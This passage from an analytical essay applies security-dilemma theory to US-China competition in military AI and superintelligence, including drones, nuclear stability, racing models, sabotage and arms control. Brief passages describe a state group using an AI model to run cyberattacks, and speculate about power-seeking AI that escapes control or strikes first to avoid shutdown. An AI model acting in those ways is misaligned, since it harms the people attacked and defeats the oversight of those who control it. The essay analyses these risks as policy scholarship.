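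Wallace also required that the growth come from the rivalry, but American motives are mixed. Rogers wanted any smaller package to repair "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created". The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first among four "increasingly aligned adversaries", but also cites munitions shortages that this year's operations exposed. Hegseth, the defence secretary, has called the extra money he wants for autonomous systems a one-time investment. A single surge followed by flat budgets would look more like restocking after a war than an arms race.

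### What each side gives as its reason

In the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth takes "the AI arms race" for granted and tells commanders that "speed wins". He orders the department to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

The strategy also sets up seven projects, each under a single leader who must report progress every month. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for "campaign planning to kill chain execution", or everything from drawing up a plan to striking a target. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant concerns deterrence. The other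 two give three million staff access to AI models and use agents for routine office work.

China's counterpart is its doctrine of "intelligentised" warfare. Chinese planners describe three overlapping stages of modernisation: mechanisation, "informationisation" (connecting sensors and weapons in networks), and intelligentisation. In the last stage, AI is supposed to help commanders understand a battle and decide faster than their opponents, and to direct large groups of unmanned vehicles. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2022 the Communist Party called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent forces. Some Chinese writers have imagined a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow.

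Each side has cited the other as a reason to develop military AI. The white paper accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through technological innovation and warned that China risked falling a technological generation behind. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that Chinese strategists had closely studied American plans for military AI. The clearest American example is Replicator, the programme that DAWG replaced. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in 2023 that it would field thousands of autonomous systems to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and people.

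These statements support the realist prediction that states build up their militaries in response to their rivals' build-ups, but they do not support the idea that the two countries are matching each other's AI. Replicator responded to Chinese ships and missiles, and would have made sense even if China had no military AI. China feared American technology in general. Each government is using AI to offset the other's overall strength, which is how a security dilemma works. Neither needs to know much about the other's algorithms to do this.

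The January strategy is weaker evidence of a response to China than its language suggests. Hegseth names no rival country in the public text, although there is a classified annex, and he writes that commercial innovation fuels the race. Most of his orders concern domestic obstacles such as access to data, security approvals and hiring. He told an audience that month that America had been running "a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*. But an official who wants to overcome a slow bureaucracy has good reason to talk about a dangerous rival. If companies had produced the same models but China had been friendly, the Pentagon would probably still have adopted them, though more slowly and with less money.

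### Software that nobody can count

AI makes Jervis's condition of distinguishability hard to meet. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the computers inside are doing, and a software update can let a drone pick its own targets without changing how it looks.

The same model can also do very different jobs. Hegseth's strategy gives leading commercial models to supply clerks, intelligence officers and people planning strikes. A Chinese analyst who learned which model the Pentagon had bought would still not know whether the Pentagon was using it to order spare parts or to choose targets. The Pentagon would have the same problem in judging how China's military was using a model.

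In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that new weapons create. One is about how a rival will use them. Before 1940 the great powers knew roughly what tanks, aircraft and radar could do, but not how Germany would combine them. The other is about how powerful the weapons will become, as with nuclear missiles early in the Cold War. AI involves both, and he thinks either could be enough to make rivals arm.

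Meserole's remedies included demonstrating new capabilities in public, as the Chinese navy had done with more than 50 drones. He also pointed out that companies that trade with each other learn what the other side can do. He favoured restricting some hardware while opening channels for the two governments to share information. Washington has since imposed the restrictions, but official channels have developed far less. The chip controls may slow China's military AI but also leave American officials less sure of how good it is.

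### Drones and cyber operations

AI's effect on the offence-defence balance is hard to establish because the evidence is mixed, even within one war. In Ukraine, small drones watch the front so closely that neither army can easily gather troops for an attack, which helps the defender. But in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia on trucks and used them to destroy bombers on their airfields, including some that were part of Russia's nuclear force.

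The cost of defence can change just as quickly. Suppose a long-range attack drone costs $35,000 and the only way to stop it is a $4 million missile, roughly the price of a modern Patriot interceptor. The defender then spends $114 for each dollar the attacker spends. Now suppose the defender has small $5,000 interceptor drones that hit half the time. Shooting down each attack drone then costs $10,000 on average, or 29 cents for each dollar the attacker spends. The Pentagon seems unsure which situation it will face, since its DAWG request includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and $14.4 billion to counter them.

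Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller conflicts have become testing grounds for military AI, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn from them. In their view, whether this makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Skills also spread beyond governments. The paper reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, though the cartels acquired human know-how rather than AI.

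In cyber operations, AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Developers can use it to fix flaws before releasing a program. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. The same year, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. AI probably favours attackers while old software remains in use, because defenders have to install each repair on every machine and an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine.

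Cyber weapons also give their owners a reason to strike early, because an intruder may lose access to a rival's network whenever the rival installs an update. In a crisis, a commander with such access could reasonably fear losing it by waiting another day.

### The pressure to automate

Machines can respond faster than people, so each side has a reason to remove people from decisions even if both would rather keep them. For example, if a state's officers need four minutes to approve a response but a rival's weapons now leave them only two, they cannot approve it in time. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors used "Terminators" that decided faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma.

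Suppose, again with invented figures, that each side's warning software raises three false alarms during a month-long crisis. If officers review every alarm and wrongly approve a response to one false alarm in 100, there is a 6 per cent chance that at least one side will open fire by mistake. If both sides let the software respond automatically, and it acts on one false alarm in ten, the chance rises to 47 per cent. Automating gives neither side an advantage, because both respond equally fast.

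Stock markets have had a similar problem. High-speed trading programs have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. No authority above states can order two armies to pause, so the two states would have to agree on their own circuit breakers in advance, and each would need some confidence that the other's software would stop when one was triggered.

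The pressure to make military decisions faster varies by type of operation. Ships still take days to cross an ocean, so a commander who decides in a second instead of an hour may gain very little. Speed matters most in cyber operations and in defence against incoming missiles, where armed forces already rely on automation. Officers also want weapons they can control, which is a powerful restraint on automation in peacetime.

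Rushing to field new systems can be dangerous well before any crisis. Under schedule pressure, the American V-22 aircraft programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre feared that talk of an AI arms race would encourage the same kind of shortcut and advised governments to avoid it. In 2021 Hicks ordered a new framework for testing military AI. Hegseth's 2026 strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to be removed, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The drive for autonomous weapons has continued under a new president, as realists would expect, but the attitude to safeguards has changed a great deal.

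Neither country has renounced autonomous weapons. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not rule out weapons that select their own targets. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them narrowly as indiscriminate machines that evolve by themselves and that nobody can switch off. The ban would therefore affect very few weapons an army would want. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules for military AI and autonomous weapons in July 2026. Hegseth, by contrast, has required contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a company's models, a demand central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

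### Nuclear decisions and submarines

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An incident in 1983 shows the danger of automating that decision. A Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system built to respond automatically would have treated the warning as real.

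Both leaders gave up little in the agreement, since neither is known to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine. It is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision, so AI could still sort the warning data, estimate how likely an attack is and list the options. A president with a few minutes to choose might accept its advice. Still, an understanding that suits both sides may last without inspectors, as the restraint over reconnaissance satellites did in the Cold War.

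Missile submarines make it easier for leaders to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, because a country whose submarines will survive an attack has time to find out whether a warning is real. In "The New Era of Counterforce" (*International Security*, 2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and computing were making nuclear forces of all kinds easier to find. If AI made submarines easy to find, leaders would again be under pressure to respond to a warning within minutes.

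AI could help find submarines mainly by interpreting sensor data sooner and with fewer mistakes. If a sensor picks up a submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour and analysts take ten hours to recognise the signal, the submarine could by then be anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square kilometres. If software recognises the signal in an hour, the area is only about 314 square kilometres, which a few aircraft could search. But the software can only work with what the sensors record. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so searchers rely heavily on sound, and a quiet submarine in a noisy sea may leave no recognisable signal. The submarine's owner can also use decoys or add noise.

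An attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time, so fleet size matters a great deal. The table is based on the assumption that finding one submarine would not change the attacker's chance of finding another.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding both of 2 at sea | Chance of finding all 8 at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 81 per cent | 43 per cent |

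The assumption understates the submarines' vulnerability, because a method that exposed one would probably expose others of the same design. Even so, the table shows that better detection threatens China more than the United States, because its missile submarines are fewer and noisier. China could compensate with more missiles on land, but those in fixed silos are easy to find, and protecting them may mean launching on warning.

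The same technology finds both missile submarines and attack submarines, and the American navy would need to find attack submarines in any war over Taiwan. An American programme meant only to protect aircraft carriers could therefore look to Beijing like preparation for a nuclear first strike.

### The dilemma as seen from Beijing

Chinese scholars also use the theory of the security dilemma. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University starts from Herz's account and finds many of its features in the AI rivalry (Xiao, 2025, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). No binding treaty governs AI, and neither government is sure what the other intends. Chinese industrial policy and military growth alarmed Washington, which tightened export controls and promised to win the AI race. Beijing took this as an attempt to contain China and deny it legitimate progress.

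The theory is convenient for a Chinese author because a pure security dilemma has no aggressor. American strategists who think China's aims are hostile would reject that premise, and many Chinese officials would reject the idea that Washington is acting only out of fear. Xiao concedes that Chinese policies contributed to American fears, but gives far more examples of American measures and mentions no Chinese military AI programme. The article is good evidence that the concept is familiar in Beijing, but little evidence of what Chinese commanders believe.

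Xiao proposes that the two countries define clear red lines for national security, keep official channels open during crises and cooperate on less sensitive matters such as AI safety. Xiao treats the understanding between Biden and Xi as a precedent, and calls rebuilding trust "the only viable path forward". Glaser's theory requires less, because a state can learn about its rival's motives from actions that a greedy state would be reluctant to take. Scharre suggests that governments could send such a signal by investing in testing military AI, or by being open about how they test it. But a country planning a surprise attack would also want reliable weapons, so spending on tests would reveal less about its motives than spending on purely defensive forces.

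Official talks have produced little beyond the nuclear statement. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint declaration. At a summit in Seoul that September, the United States endorsed a non-binding set of principles for military AI and China did not. When governments met again in Spain in February 2026, a month after Hegseth issued his strategy, neither country signed the meeting's declaration.

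## The race to superintelligence

States that fall behind in a military technology can usually catch up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States first used one, and the American monopoly in between did not stop it from taking control of Eastern Europe. Rivals might not have that much time to catch up in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the first country to build it gained a permanent, decisive lead, every other state's survival would depend on the goodwill of that country's current and future governments. Realists therefore have more reason to expect fear over superintelligence than over any other technology. As Rendall and colleagues point out, such a lead could replace anarchy, the condition realism starts from, with hierarchy.

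### How a small lead could grow

Forecasters usually expect superintelligence to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Such a system could do AI research and help build a better successor, which would do the research faster. This feedback might produce an "intelligence explosion".

If AI sped up research, a country's lead could matter more even if it stayed the same length in months. Suppose two countries are three months apart and AI then speeds up research tenfold in both. The leader would be ahead by what used to be 30 months of progress. The follower would reach the same point three months later, unless the leader stopped it.

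AI has already sped up some of this research. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. At double the pace, a three-month lag, roughly that of the best downloadable Chinese model, equals six months of progress at the earlier pace. The estimate covers only one company, and the speedup is far from an intelligence explosion. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Officials in Beijing can therefore learn that an American company is speeding up without learning why or how far it will go, and this uncertainty encourages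 them to plan for the worst.

Sceptics answer that ideas are only part of military power. A superintelligent system might quickly design a better missile, but using it would still require factories, tests and trained crews. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* adds that a leader can break away only with a breakthrough it can defend, which may not exist. Spies took key information from the original Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

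### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and thinks the United States must build it before China does. He also argues that a lead would leave time for safety work. A country six months ahead could spend three of those months checking that its AI does what its designers want and still finish first, whereas a country in a close race could not pause without falling behind. Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Later that year a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

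The safety argument is the best part of Aschenbrenner's case, but it needs a large lead and a government willing to use that lead to slow down for safety work. A three-month lead would leave little time for this, and Washington has not shown much interest in doing it. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that one of Trump's first acts in office was to rescind an order that imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner also skips the hardest step, in which Beijing would have to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or let itself be disarmed.

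An American victory might not protect democracy either. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence could defeat any foreign army, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could stage a coup, and a project run quickly and in secret would leave Congress and the courts little chance to prevent it.

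### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

All of this assumes that superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A country that used AI to multiply its wealth would be no more able to conquer a nuclear power than the United States already is to conquer North Korea.

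To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are out of reach, because thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that no one could test in advance. As a hypothetical example, if a first strike needed 1,000 separate steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole strike would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. If each step worked 99.99 per cent of the time, the strike would succeed 90 per cent of the time, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing cities. Backups would improve those odds, but the attacker's estimates would rest on simulations that might be badly wrong.

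The defender would also adapt. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, add decoys, or let a coin toss decide where its forces move, which no intelligence could predict from the information available to it. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle bombs in instead. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that if AI could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the great powers could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

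*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a lesser advantage called "subnuclear dominance". A country might have, for example, a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's power grids and other infrastructure but leave the rival's nuclear forces intact. Fearon replies that conflicts between nuclear powers resemble auctions more than wrestling matches. The losing side can raise the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends partly on how much each side cares. The threat of nuclear war would probably protect a government fighting for its existence, but it is less convincing as a response to a blackout or the loss of an island.

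Rendall and colleagues object that people trying to work out whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. The warning is fair, but it weakens Aschenbrenner's confidence as much as Fearon's. Fearon has the better case for the first years after a breakthrough, because nuclear weapons already exist and any countermeasure to them would still have to be built. But he concedes that even a partial improvement in first-strike ability could set off costly arms racing and make crises more dangerous.

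In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, points out that stability will depend on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may act even if it is wrong.

### When racing pays

Advocates of racing often say that everyone would like to stop but no one can. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that they are in effect calling the race a Prisoner's Dilemma.

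*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models when such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two identical countries each choose, once and at the same time, between careful and accelerated development. One of them is certain to build AGI. The winner receives A, and the loser receives a smaller but still positive amount, B, because it can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from disasters such as war or losing control of the AI.

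A country that accelerates while its rival is careful raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), but loses *c*. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 25 per cent, so the gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20. If *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and expect 50 each, although they would expect 60 each if both were careful. If *c* is 30, a country that accelerates alone expects only 50 instead of 60, so mutual care becomes stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that is careful while its rival accelerates expects 10 instead of 30. The countries then have to find a way to trust each other to be careful.

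Abraham and colleagues also spread the decision over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. With *c* still at 10, accelerating has a net advantage of 10 when AGI arrives. If careful development earns 2 more than accelerating in each round before then, and each country commits to one strategy until the end, careful development by both is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one in six. The future cooperation that Jervis relied on counts for less as AGI approaches, so faster progress of the kind METR found makes restraint harder to sustain.

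The model is deliberately simple. Both countries have the same information and judge the risks identically, which real governments rarely do. In the model, a disaster is also equally harmful whether one country accelerates or both, so a country whose rival is already racing gains no safety by holding back. Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing that assumption. Adapting the basic arming example from the first section shows the effect of doing so.

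Suppose each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 10. Its probability is *q*1 if one side races and *q*2 if both do. When the rival holds back, restraint yields 4 and racing yields 5 − 10*q*1, so restraint is better if *q*1 exceeds 0.1. When the rival races, restraint yields −10*q*1 and racing yields 2 − 10*q*2, so restraint is better only if *q*2 exceeds *q*1 by more than 0.2. The table gives the expected payoffs for three sets of beliefs about these probabilities.

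| Chance of disaster if one races, and if both do | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 4.5 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 20% and 30% | 3 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% and 50% | 3 | 4 | −3 | −2 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

The governments in all three rows want the same things and differ only in how dangerous they think racing is, so their beliefs about risk determine whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game with no reason to race. Two rivals may also believe different things, and one optimistic government is enough to start a race. If Washington accepts the figures in the top row and Beijing those in the middle row, Washington will race. Beijing would have preferred mutual restraint, but once it expects Washington to race, it does better by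 racing too.

The evidence about risk is too thin to settle disagreements. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The reasons for expecting it resemble realism, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and less chance of being switched off. People and an AI could also face a security dilemma. If people feared that the AI would take over, and the AI expected them to shut it down, both would have a reason to act first.

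### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's case but draw the opposite conclusion. Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up. But the faster it improved, the less time there would be to develop ways of controlling it. An AI able to defeat the world's armies could defeat its owner's army too if it escaped control. If rivals believed such a system was coming, they would also have good reason to attack before it was finished.

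They argue that a country could race without much risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project, or expected to win themselves. If the rivals did not understand the stakes, there would be no one to race against. The project would be very hard to hide because its data centres would be enormous. And if the rivals expected to win, the race would be too close for anyone to pause for safety.

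They conclude that the situation is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Two numbers in their payoff table seem to be swapped, because the table as printed makes restraint the best choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts their text. If the two are switched back, mutual restraint yields 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, compared with 67 per cent in the basic arming example. If they are right about the stakes, inspectors would not have to catch every violation, since even a little confidence in the rival's restraint would be enough to justify holding back.

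That conclusion depends heavily on how a government ranks the possible disasters. Katzke and Futerman themselves imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead despite the danger to humanity. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would lead it to hold back instead. But their argument assumes that states mainly want to be safe, and a greedy state that valued domination highly enough might still prefer to race alone.

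### Sabotage and preventive attack

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using threats to discourage racing. They compare their idea to nuclear deterrence and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether by quietly corrupting its training or by bombing its data centres. The rivals would have reason to act because they would be in danger whether the project succeeded or its owner lost control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists and want to make it safer, for example by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on the steps by which a conflict might escalate. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they imagine Beijing pulling ahead and Washington threatening cyberattacks to stop it.

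The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike before the danger was visible, based on its guess about what a rival's computers were doing. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that such buildings are vulnerable, but neither host country had nuclear weapons.

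History suggests that governments are much less willing to attack a rival that could retaliate on a large scale. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not act.

It is also doubtful whether an attack could delay the rival for long enough. Suppose China were six months behind. Corrupting one training run might delay an American company by six weeks, which would leave China well behind and would not slow the company's American competitors. To catch up, China would have to delay several companies by six months each, probably by destroying many data centres in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Mueller similarly argues that attacks small enough to deny may also achieve little. Threatening to respond in kind might not deter such attacks, though, since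 a state that is losing the race would gladly see both countries' AI projects damaged.

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examine which conditions would make leaders consider a preventive attack. The danger grows if leaders believe that AGI will transform the balance of power. Explaining powerful AI to policymakers could therefore make an attack more likely, as the newsletter Import AI pointed out. But explaining its dangers could also make them more willing to hold back, as in the disaster example, so the effect of better information is hard to predict.

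Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would start a war over activity that looks harmless, citing Burdette and Demelash as well as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). But they do not rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an intelligence explosion that was plainly under way might seem worse. The race also adds to the danger over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

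In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes urges Washington to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first. Stealing the technology would be far less dangerous than bombing it, but Stokes admits that American intelligence agencies have not organised themselves for that kind of theft in decades. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how they might someday be used. On the evidence so far, a nuclear power is unlikely to attack another's data centres deliberately. Theft and minor cyberattacks are much more plausible, and either might escalate if the victim mistook it for the start of a larger attack.

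Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare for a rival's sudden military advances, without trying to win the race or slow it. Defensive realists should like this approach, because spare data centres and better network security threaten no one directly. But these measures would also help an American project survive an attack, so they might not fully reassure Beijing.

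### Is China racing?

The strongest argument for an American race to superintelligence assumes that China is trying to build it first. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear to be racing, at least in public. They found neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and thought American companies and officials were the main promoters of the idea of a race.

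Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, gives a different reason for doubt in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He thinks the United States and China are competing over several things, including models, computing power, global standards and the use of AI in robots and factories. By his figures, American companies controlled about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power in January 2026 and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. But he thinks China might lead in spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in some areas and neither wins outright.

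Events since January have supported some of this. China's best downloadable models have stayed close to the best American models, although its largest data centres are far smaller than America's. Kahl also worried that sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would help Chinese companies spread their technology. The sales have mattered less than he feared, because Beijing refused most deliveries.

Those refusals are some of the best evidence that China is not racing. A government that expected the next year or two to decide its survival would take every good chip it could get and worry about depending on American suppliers later. Putting independence first makes sense only if the competition will be long. Chinese companies have also continued to publish many of their best models, which American developers can study. And the headline targets of the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, released in August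 2025, were for how widely people and businesses would use AI.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long described AGI as its goal. Chinese firms rent advanced chips abroad, which suggests they want more computing power than Beijing lets them import. China has also proposed export controls on AI technologies, a small step towards the restrictions that Rendall and colleagues had not yet seen.

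A secret state project is possible, but one large enough to win would need data centres and electricity on a scale that foreign governments should notice. Beijing more likely means to stay close behind and copy what works. Mueller thinks such a "fast follower" might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, and would find spying more useful than bombing. Jake Sullivan, who wanted the largest possible lead over China when he was national security adviser, now treats whether China is racing to the frontier as an open question. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) includes it among the assumptions on which a strategy should not depend.

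China's intentions could change quickly, perhaps in response to American behaviour. In the middle row of the disaster table, a government races only because it expects its rival to. If Chinese leaders see the risks that way, American officials may help to start a race by insisting that one is already under way. Signs of a change would include Chinese companies keeping their best models secret, the government pooling their chips in one project, and Beijing accepting foreign chips that it now turns away.

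### Agreements with no one to enforce them

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

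Two weeks later the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He has no power to make them do it. Realists would expect both the weakness of the Paris Call and the absence of the two countries whose restraint matters most. But neither appeal tests realism very hard. The Paris Call committed its signatories to so little that signing it would have shown almost nothing about a government's willingness to accept limits, and the year Guterres gave has barely begun.

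A better test would be an offer to limit the largest AI projects and let the other side verify the limits. Katzke and Futerman think this is practical because a superintelligence project would need data centres that satellites can see. They draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian technology and examine it without exposing other secrets. Katzke and Futerman believe superintelligence meets both conditions while still under development, though AI in general does not.

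Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, since its military and civilian forms are often identical and both are spread throughout the economy. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. They have the stronger argument. Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing, and the companies that could train a superintelligence also use their data centres to serve ordinary customers. Limits on the total number of chips would be easier to check, but both countries would have to give up commercial uses of AI as well, and more efficient training methods could make the limits obsolete.

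Shared danger might still bring the two governments together. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states start by sharing what they learn about keeping AI under control, which needs no treaty. Each state has a reason to do this because none gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety research raises more concern about relative gains, because a method that makes an AI follow its owner's instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

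## Companies and agencies inside the state

Private companies build nearly all of the leading AI models, and one company, SpaceX, launches most American satellites. Governments that want to compete in either field have to work through organisations with their own interests. Realists can still treat each state as a unitary actor, but only as long as these organisations usually do roughly what a government concerned with survival would want.

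### Routines, bargains and exaggerated threats

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to compare three ways of explaining what a government does. In the rational-actor model, which realists normally use, the analyst looks for a goal that an action would have served and assumes that the government acted for that reason. In the organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations that follow standard procedures. Leaders can start or stop these procedures but seldom change them quickly. In the bureaucratic model, officials with different jobs want different things, and policy is the bargain they reach, even if none of them would have chosen it alone.

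The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but its crews laid out the launch sites in the same pattern as at home and hardly camouflaged them, so American analysts recognised them in aerial photographs. Anyone who assumes a single Soviet purpose has to explain why Moscow would hide the shipments but not the launch sites. Allison's organisational explanation is that different parts of the Soviet military handled the shipping and the construction, and the construction crews did what they had always done.

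Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that presidents choose the officials who argue in front of them and can overrule them. Blaming the bureaucracy may therefore excuse leaders for decisions they made themselves. Allison's models are most useful when the government did something other than what its leader ordered.

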